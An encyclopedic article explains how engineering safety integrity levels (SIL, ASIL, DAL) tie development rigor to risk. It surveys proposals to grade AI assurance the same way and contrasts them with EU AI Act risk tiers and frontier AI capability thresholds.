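# AI Safety Integrity Levels: Proposals to Grade AI Assurance the Way SIL and ASIL Grade Engineering

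## How SIL and ASIL tie engineering rigor to risk

A safety integrity level is a grade that engineers give to a safety function, which is anything a machine must do to keep people from harm, such as stopping a blade when somebody lifts its cover. The grade depends on the risk if the function fails, and it determines how rigorously engineers must design, test, review and document the function. It often also limits how frequently the function may fail. Factories, railways, aircraft and cars all have such schemes, and several authors and standards bodies have proposed similar ones for artificial intelligence (AI).

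IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, defines four Safety Integrity Levels, from SIL 1 (lowest) to SIL 4 (highest). ISO 26262 adapts it for cars, with four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, from ASIL A (lowest) to ASIL D (highest).

IEC 61508 grew out of an earlier dispute over whether to trust software in safety systems. Before the 1980s, electromechanical relays handled the logic in these systems, and many safety engineers distrusted programmable controllers when they arrived. They objected that software was harder to inspect and verify than wiring, and that its faults could stay hidden for a long time until a particular condition triggered them (Lundteigen, 2026, *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*). The standard, first published in 1998, allows engineers to use software for safety but requires more care as the risk rises.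 Such standards therefore include rules for determining the integrity level and selecting safety measures to match it (Adler and Klaes, 2022, *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*).

### The level belongs to a function

The IEC's basic guide to its standard (IEC, 2004) gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. A hazard analysis finds that when an operator lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. A risk assessment then determines how certain this must be, based on how badly a failure could injure the operator and how often the cover is lifted. The injury could be anything from a bruised hand to a severed one, and an operator might lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. Worse injuries and more frequent lifting require a higher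 level, and this example requires SIL 2. The SIL applies to the safety function rather than the whole machine, and it covers the interlock switch, circuit, motor and brake because the function needs all of them.

One product can contain functions at several levels. On the Copenhagen Metro, the interlocking and train speed control are SIL 4, while the doors are SIL 3 (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Vendors sell "SIL 3" components, but the label means only that no function using the component can be rated above SIL 3, according to an IEC text that appears in *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?*, a page from the automation equipment maker Omron. On this definition, a function built with an AI model can have a SIL, but the model itself cannot.

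For each SIL there is a band of permitted failure rates, and the unit depends on how often the machine needs the function. If that is less than once a year on average, the measure is the probability that the function fails when the machine calls on it. For functions in more frequent or continuous use, the measure is dangerous failures per hour. Lundteigen gives these bands:

| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
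|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A SIL 2 function with a failure probability of 0.005 may fail once in 200 demands. If the dangerous situation arises once a year, it will go uncontrolled once in 200 years. The British safety regulator HSE typically assumes that a human operator fails to act correctly once in ten demands, and once in a hundred at best. This range roughly matches the SIL 1 band. At the strict end of SIL 4, a continuously running function would fail dangerously about once in 100,000 years. Railway signalling depends on SIL 4 functions, but some other industries exclude the level because they consider it unrealistic to build and operate.

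### From a hazard to an ASIL

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) describes how carmakers arrive at a level. Analysts describe a vehicle function, list the ways it could malfunction, and pair each malfunction with driving situations in which it could hurt someone. Each pair is a hazardous event. According to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020), they rate each event as if the function had no internal safety mechanisms, so any mechanisms already planned do not lower the level.

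Every hazardous event gets three ratings. Severity is how badly the accident would hurt people. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, not how often the malfunction occurs. Controllability is how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm after the failure. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) lists the classes in words. The percentages below come from an annex to Part 3 of ISO 26262, which has no figure for E1.

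| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable: 99% or more of drivers avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low: under 1% of operating time | Normally controllable: 90% to 99% avoid harm |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium: 1% to 10% of operating time | Difficult or impossible to control: under 90% avoid harm |
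| 4 | (no such class) | High: over 10% of operating time | (no such class) |

Analysts can look up exposure for many situations in a catalogue from the German car industry association. They rate controllability by how well an average driver, fit to drive and with ordinary training, could prevent the accident. Other road users count too if they can act to prevent it.

The three ratings lead to a level through a table of 36 cells:

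| | S1 C1 | S1 C2 | S1 C3 | S2 C1 | S2 C2 | S2 C3 | S3 C1 | S3 C2 | S3 C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | A |
| E2 | – | – | – | – | – | A | – | A | B |
| E3 | – | – | A | – | A | B | A | B | C |
| E4 | – | A | B | A | B | C | B | C | D |

The sum of the three class numbers determines the ASIL: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Events with a lower sum, or with any class of zero, such as S0 for no injuries, get no ASIL. They are labeled QM, for quality management, and ordinary engineering practice is enough for them. One cell in the table is rated D, and half are QM.

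Adding the class numbers makes sense because the exposure and controllability scales are roughly logarithmic. A step up in exposure means about ten times as much time in the dangerous situation, and a step up in controllability class means about ten times as many drivers who fail to avoid the harm, so adding the numbers comes close to multiplying probabilities. Severity has no such natural unit, but the table gives one step of severity the same weight as one step of either probability. The results can look odd. For example, a possibly fatal, uncontrollable event in a very rare situation (S3, E1, C3) gets ASIL A, the same as a common event with light or moderate injuries that most drivers avoid (S1, E4, C2).

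Lohn gives some self-steering failures as examples of ASIL D and the loss of the rear lights on both sides as an example of ASIL A, but doesn't give the ratings behind these levels. Simple rules from *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for hazard analysis by language models, help fill in the missing ratings. The rules are a rough baseline and are not part of ISO 26262.

Suppose a steering motor turns a car traveling at 130 km/h into the path of a truck traveling at 80 km/h, on a highway in clear weather. A speed difference of 30 km/h or more counts as S3, and ordinary highway driving counts as E4. The driver has a fraction of a second to overpower the motor, so C3 is reasonable. The sum is 10, so the event is rated ASIL D.

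Now suppose both rear lights fail on a dark highway. Highway driving starts at E4, but low visibility lowers it to E3. The driver behind can prevent the accident and will usually see the car in the headlights in time, so the event is rated C2. If that driver brakes late and hits the car with a speed difference of 20 km/h, the severity is S2. The sum is 7, which makes the event ASIL A. An analyst who assumed a 35 km/h impact instead would choose S3, and that one debatable judgment would raise the sum to 8 and the level to ASIL B.

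The analysts then write a safety goal for the event, such as that the steering must never turn the car against the driver's intention, and give the goal the event's ASIL. Each requirement that engineers derive from the goal inherits that level, including the requirements for individual hardware and software components. A component that serves several goals takes the highest ASIL among them.

### What engineers must do at each level

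Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, lists 75 development techniques and gives a recommendation for each technique at each ASIL. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) reproduces one of the tables from Part 6, on how software should handle errors. In the table, "++" means highly recommended, "+" means recommended, and "o" means no recommendation for or against.

| Method of error handling | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
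|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery mechanism | + | + | + | + |
| Graceful degradation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
| Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

Graceful degradation means the system keeps working with reduced function after a fault. Independent parallel redundancy means separately built units do the same job at the same time. Both are highly recommended for the steering hazard, at ASIL D. For the rear lights, at ASIL A, nothing in this table is highly recommended, and there is no recommendation about redundancy.

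IEC 61508 works in much the same way. Lundteigen gives the example of an ABB industrial controller whose safety manual permits function block diagrams, a graphical programming language, for functions up to SIL 3. The manual permits sequential function charts, another graphical language, only up to SIL 2.

### Risk class, failure rate and rigor

People use "ASIL D" to mean three different things. The first is a class of risk, which applies before anyone has designed anything, where a malfunction could kill someone in a common situation and few drivers could prevent it. The second is a target failure rate, which for ASIL D hardware is 10 random failures in a billion hours, according to Schildbach. The third is the rigor that the tables of methods require.

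In practice, these meanings do not always match. ASIL B and ASIL C have the same hardware target, 100 failures in a billion hours, although they stand for different risks and call for different methods. Hardware wears out at rates that engineers can measure, but software fails only because somebody specified, wrote or used it wrongly, so the failure rate is largely irrelevant to software. Another IEC text, in Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean*, therefore generally limits numerical proof of the targets to random hardware failures. Assessors judge software by the methods used to develop it, and "SIL 3 software" is shorthand for software developed with techniques suitable for a SIL 3 function.

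So rigor stands in for a failure rate that nobody can measure well, and whether more rigor lowers that rate is a separate question. ISO 26262 lets software with a long record in the field bypass the process if its developers can show an incident rate below one per billion hours for ASIL D, or below one per million hours for ASIL A.

Comparisons between AI and integrity levels often use the failure rate alone. Lohn compared the best image classifiers of 2020, which mislabeled more than one image in a hundred, with the SIL bands and found the classifiers orders of magnitude too unreliable. Lohn concedes that reading the levels as tolerable failure rates does the standards a disservice. The comparison is also inexact because a wrong label on one image is a component error, while the bands apply to dangerous failures of a whole function.

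### Aircraft software and severity alone

Design Assurance Levels (DALs) for aircraft software run from E (lowest) to A (highest), the reverse of the ASIL order. The level depends on the worst effect a failure could have. Lohn lists five categories of effect (catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and no effect) and gives approximate hourly failure rates for the top four levels: 10⁻⁹ for DAL A, 10⁻⁷ for B, 10⁻⁵ for C and 10⁻³ for D.

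The aircraft scheme has no separate score for exposure or for the crew's chance of recovering. If a software failure could bring down an airliner, the software is DAL A, however rarely the dangerous situation arises. A car hazard that could be fatal can be rated ASIL A, or receive no ASIL at all, if the situation is rare enough and drivers can cope with it. Assessors therefore make fewer estimates under the aircraft scheme, but engineers must spend effort on some remote dangers that the car scheme would exclude.

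### The entry on AI in IEC 61508

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, before the rise of deep learning, and mentions AI in a table of software design techniques in Part 3. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) quotes the entry, "Artificial intelligence / fault correction", which is rated "not recommended" for SIL 2 to SIL 4. The rating for SIL 1 is neutral (*AI at work*, 2021). The next row, on dynamic reconfiguration, where a system rearranges itself while running, has the same rating for SIL 2 to SIL 4. Part 7 describes AI that helps to forecast and correct faults, using rules that might come directly from the specifications. That sounds more like the expert systems of the time than a neural network trained on examples.

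Braband and Schäbe, who work at Siemens Mobility and the certifier TÜV Rheinland, read the entry narrowly, as covering only AI that reacts to a fault in the control system and so makes the system unpredictable. They consider AI that is itself the control function a feature of the design, which the entry would not cover. They would set its SIL by the usual methods, since a hazard analyst treats any controller as a black box. The assessment would change, however, because a trained model makes errors at some statistical rate, so part of the permitted rate of random dangerous failures has to be allocated to the model.

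Others read the standard as close to a ban on AI. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, write that it practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures, and they list properties that AI may put at risk, including correctness against the specification, understandability, predictable behavior and a testable design. They add that ISO 26262 has no entry on AI and so does not advise against it. Lundteigen also reads the 2010 edition as not permitting AI, arguing that training data give only an implicit specification and that nobody can review a trained model as they would review code. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) falls in between. It ties the entry to fault correction but takes the view that current standards disallow or strongly prohibit probabilistic behavior and continued learning in safety functions.

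The wording favors Braband and Schäbe. The row is about fault correction, and "not recommended" is weaker than "forbidden", since a developer may still use the technique after justifying it to the assessor. But the narrow reading helps developers less than it seems to. The worry behind the entry, that nobody can predict or verify what the system will do, applies at least as much to a trained network that runs the machine, and IEC 61508 has no methods designed to check one. In railways, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train maker Alstom, report that AI is still confined to functions that are not safety-critical. A more detailed ISO/IEC specification on AI and functional safety, TS 22440, is still in development.

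## Proposals for AI integrity levels

Proposals for grading AI differ mainly in what they grade. Some proposals keep the ordinary SIL, which depends on the function and not on the technology inside it. Others add a factor specific to the AI, such as how difficult its task is or whether engineers know how to check it. The security researcher Susanna Cox grades by consequence alone, as the aircraft scheme does. Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, would drop tables of levels for AI and argue for each system's safety individually.

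### The ordinary SIL, with a budget for errors

Braband and Schäbe propose the smallest change. Their black-box SIL depends only on what happens if the AI fails and whether anything else could prevent the harm. On this basis, a self-driving car and a nursing robot that gives out medicine or carries patients surely need a SIL. An assistance system normally doesn't need one if a human can always override it. Whether face recognition needs one depends on what the result triggers.

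*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that engineers assessing ordinary software rely on rigorous techniques rather than a measured failure rate. Braband and Schäbe instead set a numerical limit on a trained model's mistakes.

Their example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using a single measured number. The measurements for each kind of object follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the system answers "right" whenever the number is above a threshold z. Suppose the dangerous mistake is to call a left object "right". Its probability is

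α = 1 − Φ((z − m) / σ)

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation for left objects, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

A SIL 1 function may fail in at most 0.1 of demands. Braband and Schäbe give 0.05 of this to the hardware and 0.05 to the AI. The AI can't spend its whole share on α, because it has to learn m and σ from examples and the estimates could be wrong. They therefore replace both estimates with pessimistic bounds, and write γ for the probability that a true value lies beyond its bound. With two bounds, the AI's budget is

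0.05 = α + 2γ

which they split into α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

They leave the rest of the calculation to the reader, but it shows how much scarce data raises the threshold. If m and σ were known exactly, α = 0.025 would put the threshold 1.96 standard deviations above the mean. The pessimistic bounds move it to about 2.6 estimated standard deviations with 100 examples of left objects, and to about 3.6 with 20. Because a higher threshold makes the system call more right objects "left", a designer with few examples gets a system that is safe but often makes this harmless error.

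At SIL 4 the whole function may fail in at most 0.0001 of demands, and the same split leaves an α of 0.000025. The threshold is then more than four standard deviations from the mean, even if m and σ are known perfectly. At that distance, the answer depends almost entirely on whether the bell curve is the right model, and a sample of ordinary size has hardly any data there to check it. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes that the true model is known.

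For a neural network, an assessor would also have to establish that the training data represent the conditions of use, that the system can detect outliers, and that the error probability gives more weight to more serious mistakes. Braband and Schäbe ask whether anyone can produce a safety argument that satisfies a standard such as IEC 61508 for a small test problem, in which points on a plane fall into two classes and nothing is known about what generated them. If no one can, they conclude, at least some kinds of AI are unusable for safety functions.

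The budget also gives a rough upper limit on the SILs this approach can reach. In 2022 Adler and Klaes, the Fraunhofer researchers, put the error rate of models on common classification tasks at between one in ten and one in a thousand. If each demand needs one correct classification and the AI gets half the budget, a model at the better end of that range would fit into SIL 2, where its share is 0.005, but not into SIL 3, where it is 0.0005. Railway signalling is harder still. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that the accuracy target for AI models is typically 80% to 99%, which is too low to meet the hazard rates that SIL 3 and SIL 4 permit.

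Braband and Schäbe see two ways to avoid all this. A risk analysis may show that the AI's mistakes have no critical consequences, in which case the AI needs no SIL. Otherwise, a simpler conventional system with the necessary SIL can detect and block the AI's dangerous decisions, so that safety depends entirely on the conventional system.

Carmakers have further options under the existing rules. Lohn points out that two sufficiently independent ASIL B components can together meet an ASIL D requirement, and an ASIL A and an ASIL B component can meet ASIL C. Independence is hard to achieve with AI because two networks trained on similar data tend to fail on the same inputs. A manufacturer could also restrict self-driving cars to dry, sunny regions to reduce exposure, or let a human intervene.

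### A SIL adjusted for the difficulty of the task

A black-box SIL is the same for a network that reads a temperature gauge and one that recognizes pedestrians if their failures would be equally dangerous, even though the second is much harder to specify and test. *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert, Millet and colleagues, 2023) proposes an AI-SIL that combines the function's SIL with the complexity of the AI's task. That complexity has two parts, input entropy (roughly, how varied and unpredictable the inputs are) and output non-determinism (roughly, how loosely the input determines the output). The AI-SIL then guides the choice of development and verification methods. The paper illustrates the scheme with examples from cars, aviation and medicine.

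The AI-SIL fills a real gap, but its levels don't mean the same thing as SILs. A SIL is a class of risk with a band of permitted failure rates. A high AI-SIL could mean that failure would be terrible, that the task is hard, or some of both, so it can't be matched to a failure rate. It only makes sense as a grade of rigor. That is a good use for a grade, but it works only if engineers know which methods make a trained model safer, and by how much.

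*A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) uses a tool to estimate, from an AI system's properties, which SIL the system could achieve. The tool is itself a small neural network with an explanatory component. The estimate is like a vendor's "SIL 3" label on a component, and a hazard analysis still has to determine which SIL the function needs.

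### Usage levels and technology classes in TR 5469

ISO and IEC took another approach in TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024. Its example scheme has two scales, one for how a system uses AI and one for how well engineers can assure the technology, but neither measures how badly a failure could hurt someone. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the report unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

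The usage levels are:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but can't make its decisions automatically, for example a diagnostic aid |
| B1 | Used only to develop the system, where the resulting function can make automatic decisions |
| B2 | Used only to develop the system, where the resulting function can't make automatic decisions |
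| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function, and kept from affecting it, for example by a sandbox |

The technology classes run from I to III. In Class I, engineers can develop and review the AI under existing safety standards. A simple linear formula with parameters set by hand would qualify, and so would a learned one if engineers can analyze and verify what it learned. Class II technology doesn't fully fit the existing standards, but engineers can identify extra methods that make up the difference. In Class III, they can't identify such methods. One product may contain technology from several classes. For example, the C++ libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the trained network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

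A second table joins the two scales:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing safety standards | Existing concepts plus an appropriate set of extra requirements for that usage level | No adequate methods known at publication |
| D | Existing safety standards | Existing safety standards | Existing safety standards |

The Class III column adds little to the definition of Class III, which covers technology that nobody knows how to assure. In practice, the scheme therefore depends on who decides whether a given network is Class II or Class III, and on what evidence. It has no test for this, and the answer will change as verification methods improve. The scheme sorts AI by whether engineers can yet proceed, but they still need a SIL to know how much risk reduction the function must provide.

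The distinction between levels C and D matters for Braband and Schäbe's second way out, which uses a conventional guard to take the AI out of the safety function. The AI can still steer the machine into danger more often, which places more demands on the guard. TR 5469 gives almost this exact case as its example of level C, where a Class III network is still unacceptable. To reach level D, the developer would have to show that the AI can't affect the guard at all, including how often the guard has to act.

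In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) objects that the report describes the wrong kind of system. The counterexample is adaptive control, one of the first safety-critical uses of neural networks. After an airliner lost all its aerodynamic controls and crashed at Sioux City in 1989, NASA fitted an MD-11 with a network that turned the pilot's ordinary steering inputs into changes of engine thrust. The network had been trained in advance and kept adapting in flight. Later experiments on a modified F-15 aimed to help pilots keep control after damage.

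Ladkin quotes a description of an AI system as a model that stores knowledge and an algorithm that queries it, for example to make a prediction. The algorithm contains little knowledge of the application, so ordinary software methods can often assure it. An adaptive controller, by contrast, contains the neural network and sends commands directly to the engines or control surfaces, where a wrong command can cause an accident. Ladkin concludes that the report doesn't adequately address such controllers.

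The published text weakens the objection by using different terms. It describes learned parameters that store the knowledge and a model that computes an output from them. A neural controller fits this description fairly well, with its weights as the parameters. But Ladkin's conclusion still holds on other grounds. The table limits usage levels A1 to C to training during development and allows learning during operation only at level D. NASA's controller kept learning while it flew the aircraft, so the scheme doesn't cover it.

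### The successor and the car standards

TR 5469 contains guidance but no requirements, although Ladkin notes that courts may still treat such documents as a guide to good professional practice. Its successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project entry describes Part 1 as meant for use alongside the applicable functional safety standards, which suggests that the SIL will stay. The series covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI as a development tool. The BSI summary also lists general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. The voting and comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on April 11, 2026, according to the record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

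One debate around the drafting is whether to regulate AI only lightly if it reduces risk by less than SIL 1 requires. Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, favors asking for managed requirements, managed configurations and solid proof that the concept is valid. The mailing list post, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, describes this as the group's current direction. The worry is that people feed data into a system and are satisfied when it behaves well. Kindermann also expects that engineers could one day have to defend leaving AI out of a product if it would have prevented an accident.

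In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in cars. It keeps the ASIL rather than adding a new integrity level, and its contents list includes a clause on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems (ISO, 2024). Besides systematic errors and random hardware errors, it also covers what its abstract calls "output insufficiencies", where an AI component's output is not good enough. For example, a pedestrian detector could miss someone in an unusual costume even though no part of it is broken.

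ISO is now turning the specification into a series of full standards. On October 7, 2026, it registered the first part, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which covers definitions and concepts. A second part will cover general requirements and the AI safety lifecycle. According to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, work began in June 2026 on a separate report that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases.

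### Grading by consequence

Susanna Cox's *AI DAL* (2024) covers security against deliberate attacks and models its AI-DAL on the aircraft levels. Cox doubts that requiring safety-critical software engineering across AI development is realistic, so a graded scheme is a natural alternative. Grading by consequence alone suits security better than it suits accidents. A car hazard gets a lower level if it depends on a situation that rarely occurs by chance, but an attacker can look for that situation and wait for it.

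AI-DAL's top level, A, is too broad because it covers any physical harm as well as societal collapse. In the IEC's example of the rotating blade, whether a hand is bruised or severed affects the SIL, but AI-DAL would require the same assurance for a bruise as for the collapse of a society. If level A's requirements were strict enough for societal collapse, a large share of robots and medical devices would have to meet standards that are absurd for a bruise, while requirements practical for ordinary robots would be far too weak for the worst case. The scheme would need at least one more level to be useful for dangerous systems.

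The US military has long graded software by both consequence and autonomy. Its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, sorts software by how much control it has, from autonomous software down to software that only influences a decision. Engineers combine this category with the severity of the hazard to get a criticality index, and the standard requires a specific set of tasks for each index value. Autonomy is easier to establish than a failure probability because engineers can determine it from the design. But it is a limited substitute for controllability, since a person who formally makes the decision may lack the time or information to correct the software.

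### Assurance cases instead of levels

Adler and Klaes make the most direct case against extending the tables. Their argument, from the German AI testing and auditing project ExamAI, concerns the second half of the SIL method, where the level determines the safety measures. A standards committee could write new machine learning tables with measures for data collection, training and testing at each SIL. But the SIL 3 measures would have to be as effective for AI as the existing ones are for ordinary software, and nobody has defined how effective those are. The SIL failure probabilities don't provide that definition, because the standards apply them only to random hardware faults. If a committee did apply them to AI, current models would miss the stricter targets.

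They also think AI is attractive for the functions that fixed tables handle worst. A traditional mobile robot makes an emergency stop when something gets in its way. A more capable one would steer around the obstacle, but to do that it has to predict where a person will walk and what its sensors can't see. Each prediction rests on assumptions about the surroundings. If the engineers forgot that cyclists cross the yard, the robot could behave exactly as specified and still hit one.

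Their alternative is an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer first argues that conventional software could hardly replace the trained model, and then that the design limits the consequences of the model's errors as far as reasonably practicable. For each remaining model, the developer claims that critical errors are as improbable as is reasonably practicable and that their probability meets a target.

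The case must also state its assumptions. For example, an infrared camera that detects workers relies on body heat being visible through their clothes, so the supplier may have to restrict what workers wear. After deployment, the operator measures whether such assumptions hold, which can reveal situations nobody thought of.

Assurance cases have been in use longer than the AI-specific levels. Adler and Klaes report that the car industry already uses them heavily, but makers of industrial and farm machinery hardly use them. By contrast, Braband and Schäbe tested their budget on an invented classifier, Diemert and colleagues offer illustrations, and TR 5469 has worked examples in an annex.

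But past use of assurance cases doesn't show that they suit AI, and Adler and Klaes acknowledge several problems with them. Two auditors may reach different conclusions about the same case, and there are no agreed criteria for accepting a case. A review they cite found no plausible justification for relying on techniques that calculate confidence in an argument when making decisions about critical systems. Few people know both safety engineering and data science well enough to write or audit a case, and suppliers may not want to reveal how their components work. A checklist can be faster and cheaper because it requires less reasoning.

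Defenders of levels can add that nobody knows exactly how much safer the SIL 3 methods make ordinary software either, yet the standards work tolerably well. This reply is only partly convincing, because engineers have decades of experience with ordinary software developed in this way and very little with trained networks. A better reply is that Adler and Klaes still need a target probability for their second claim, and the SIL was designed to set such a target according to the risk.

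An assurance case cannot make up for missing evidence. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that testing alone is insufficient where very high confidence is necessary, and that assurance also requires a thorough understanding of the system's internal design. Engineers mostly lack that understanding of large neural networks, and neither filling in a table nor writing an argument supplies it.

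The two methods can also work together. The level sets how much risk reduction a function needs, and the case provides the argument that a particular AI system achieves it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends research on an ASIL equivalent for safety cases about the most capable AI models, despite long-standing reservations about SILs, because such an equivalent could clarify the process and metrics that developers follow. Standards have also moved in this direction. In 2022 Adler and Klaes complained that the draft of TR 5469 was heading toward fixed rules, but the published version calls for an overall argument that the chosen acceptance criteria fit the tolerable risk, and suggests an assurance case as one way to present it.

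## How EU risk tiers and frontier capability thresholds differ from integrity levels

Integrity levels for AI are mostly still proposals, but two other ways of grading AI are already in use. The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into risk tiers, mainly by what people use them for. The companies that train the most capable models publish frontier AI frameworks, which set capability thresholds. These are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. SIL and ASIL differ from both schemes because they start from a safety function and the risk if it fails.

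| | SIL and ASIL | EU AI Act | Frontier AI frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the grade | A safety function | An AI system in its intended use, or a general-purpose model | A model |
| Basis of the grade | Estimated risk if the function fails | Mostly whether the use is on a list; for models, capability, presumed from training compute | What the model can do in a few dangerous fields |
| Number of grades | Four, plus functions that need none | Four tiers of use, plus a class of models with systemic risk | Usually two or three per field |
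| Effect of the grade | Methods and failure targets that get stricter at each level | A ban, one set of duties for all high-risk systems, disclosure, or almost nothing | Tighter security, limits on use, or a halt |
| Who assigns it | The manufacturer's analysts | Legislators write the lists and providers apply them | The developer |
| Can safeguards lower it? | Independent protection outside the function can | Rarely, because the use decides | They don't change the capability, but they can make release acceptable |

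### Tiers by use in the EU AI Act

Article 3 of the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, much as safety engineers do. But providers don't have to estimate either quantity to find their tier. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems, requires disclosure for some others, such as chatbots, and places few requirements on the rest.

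Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices. AI that is such a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A program that ranks job applicants is on the list, and so is a safety component in a gas supply network.

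Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm because its role is limited. Such a system might perform a narrow procedural task, polish work a human has already completed, flag departures from past decisions for a human to review, or prepare material for an assessment. Software that converts résumés to a common format could qualify. The exemption never covers systems that profile individuals. Providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify and must document their reasons.

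Providers of all high-risk systems then have the same main duties. They must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of their data, keep documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Some of these duties can vary with the risk, as human oversight must, but the Act has no table showing how much stricter they become for a more dangerous system. By contrast, moving a function from SIL 1 to SIL 3 cuts its permitted failure rate by a factor of 100. Like level A of AI-DAL, the high-risk tier covers very different harms, from an unfair exam grade to a gas explosion.

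Under Article 7 of the Act, the Commission must make estimates like those behind an ASIL when it considers adding a use to the high-risk list in Annex III. It must weigh how widely people use such systems, how severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect, and whether a human can override the system. These criteria roughly match exposure, severity and controllability. The Commission applies them once to a whole category, whereas a carmaker rates each hazardous event. This makes classification simple and predictable, but it also puts careful and careless designs for the same use in the same tier.

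The Act also has little direct effect in the industries that developed the most finely divided grades. It leaves cars, aircraft and trains mostly to their own laws, though future rules under those laws must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account.

The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Annex III duties were to start on August 2, 2026 and the Annex I duties a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so providers need to check the current text for their deadline.

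### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The same model can help one person with homework and another with malware, so it can't be classified by a list of uses. The Act therefore has a separate class for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Providers in this class must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Training compute is easy to establish, even before training ends, but it is a crude indicator of danger.

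The Code of Practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply, adds finer grades. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, quotes the relevant measure, which requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk based on what the model can do. Signatories may also consider the model's propensities (what it tends to do) and estimates of the risk. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached, so that the provider plans ahead. But each provider defines its own tiers, so "Tier 2" at one company needn't match "Tier 2" at another, whereas SIL 2 means the same thing to every manufacturer that applies IEC 61508.

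OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Code and a similar Californian law, gives an example of such tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, a Tier 1 model gives little advantage over public information, or only minor help to experts. At Tier 2, it can help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat. At Tier 3, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or it can carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention if someone connects it to the right equipment.

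OpenAI's framework covers risks of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. That threshold determines which risks OpenAI considers, and the tiers measure how much the model could contribute to them. A higher tier therefore doesn't correspond to a known increase in expected deaths. OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and hasn't yet worked out tiers for harmful manipulation.

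### The case for grading capability

METR found capability thresholds in nine of twelve developers' frameworks. The most common thresholds cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which METR surveyed, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. They mark abilities that may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the developer does nothing to reduce it.

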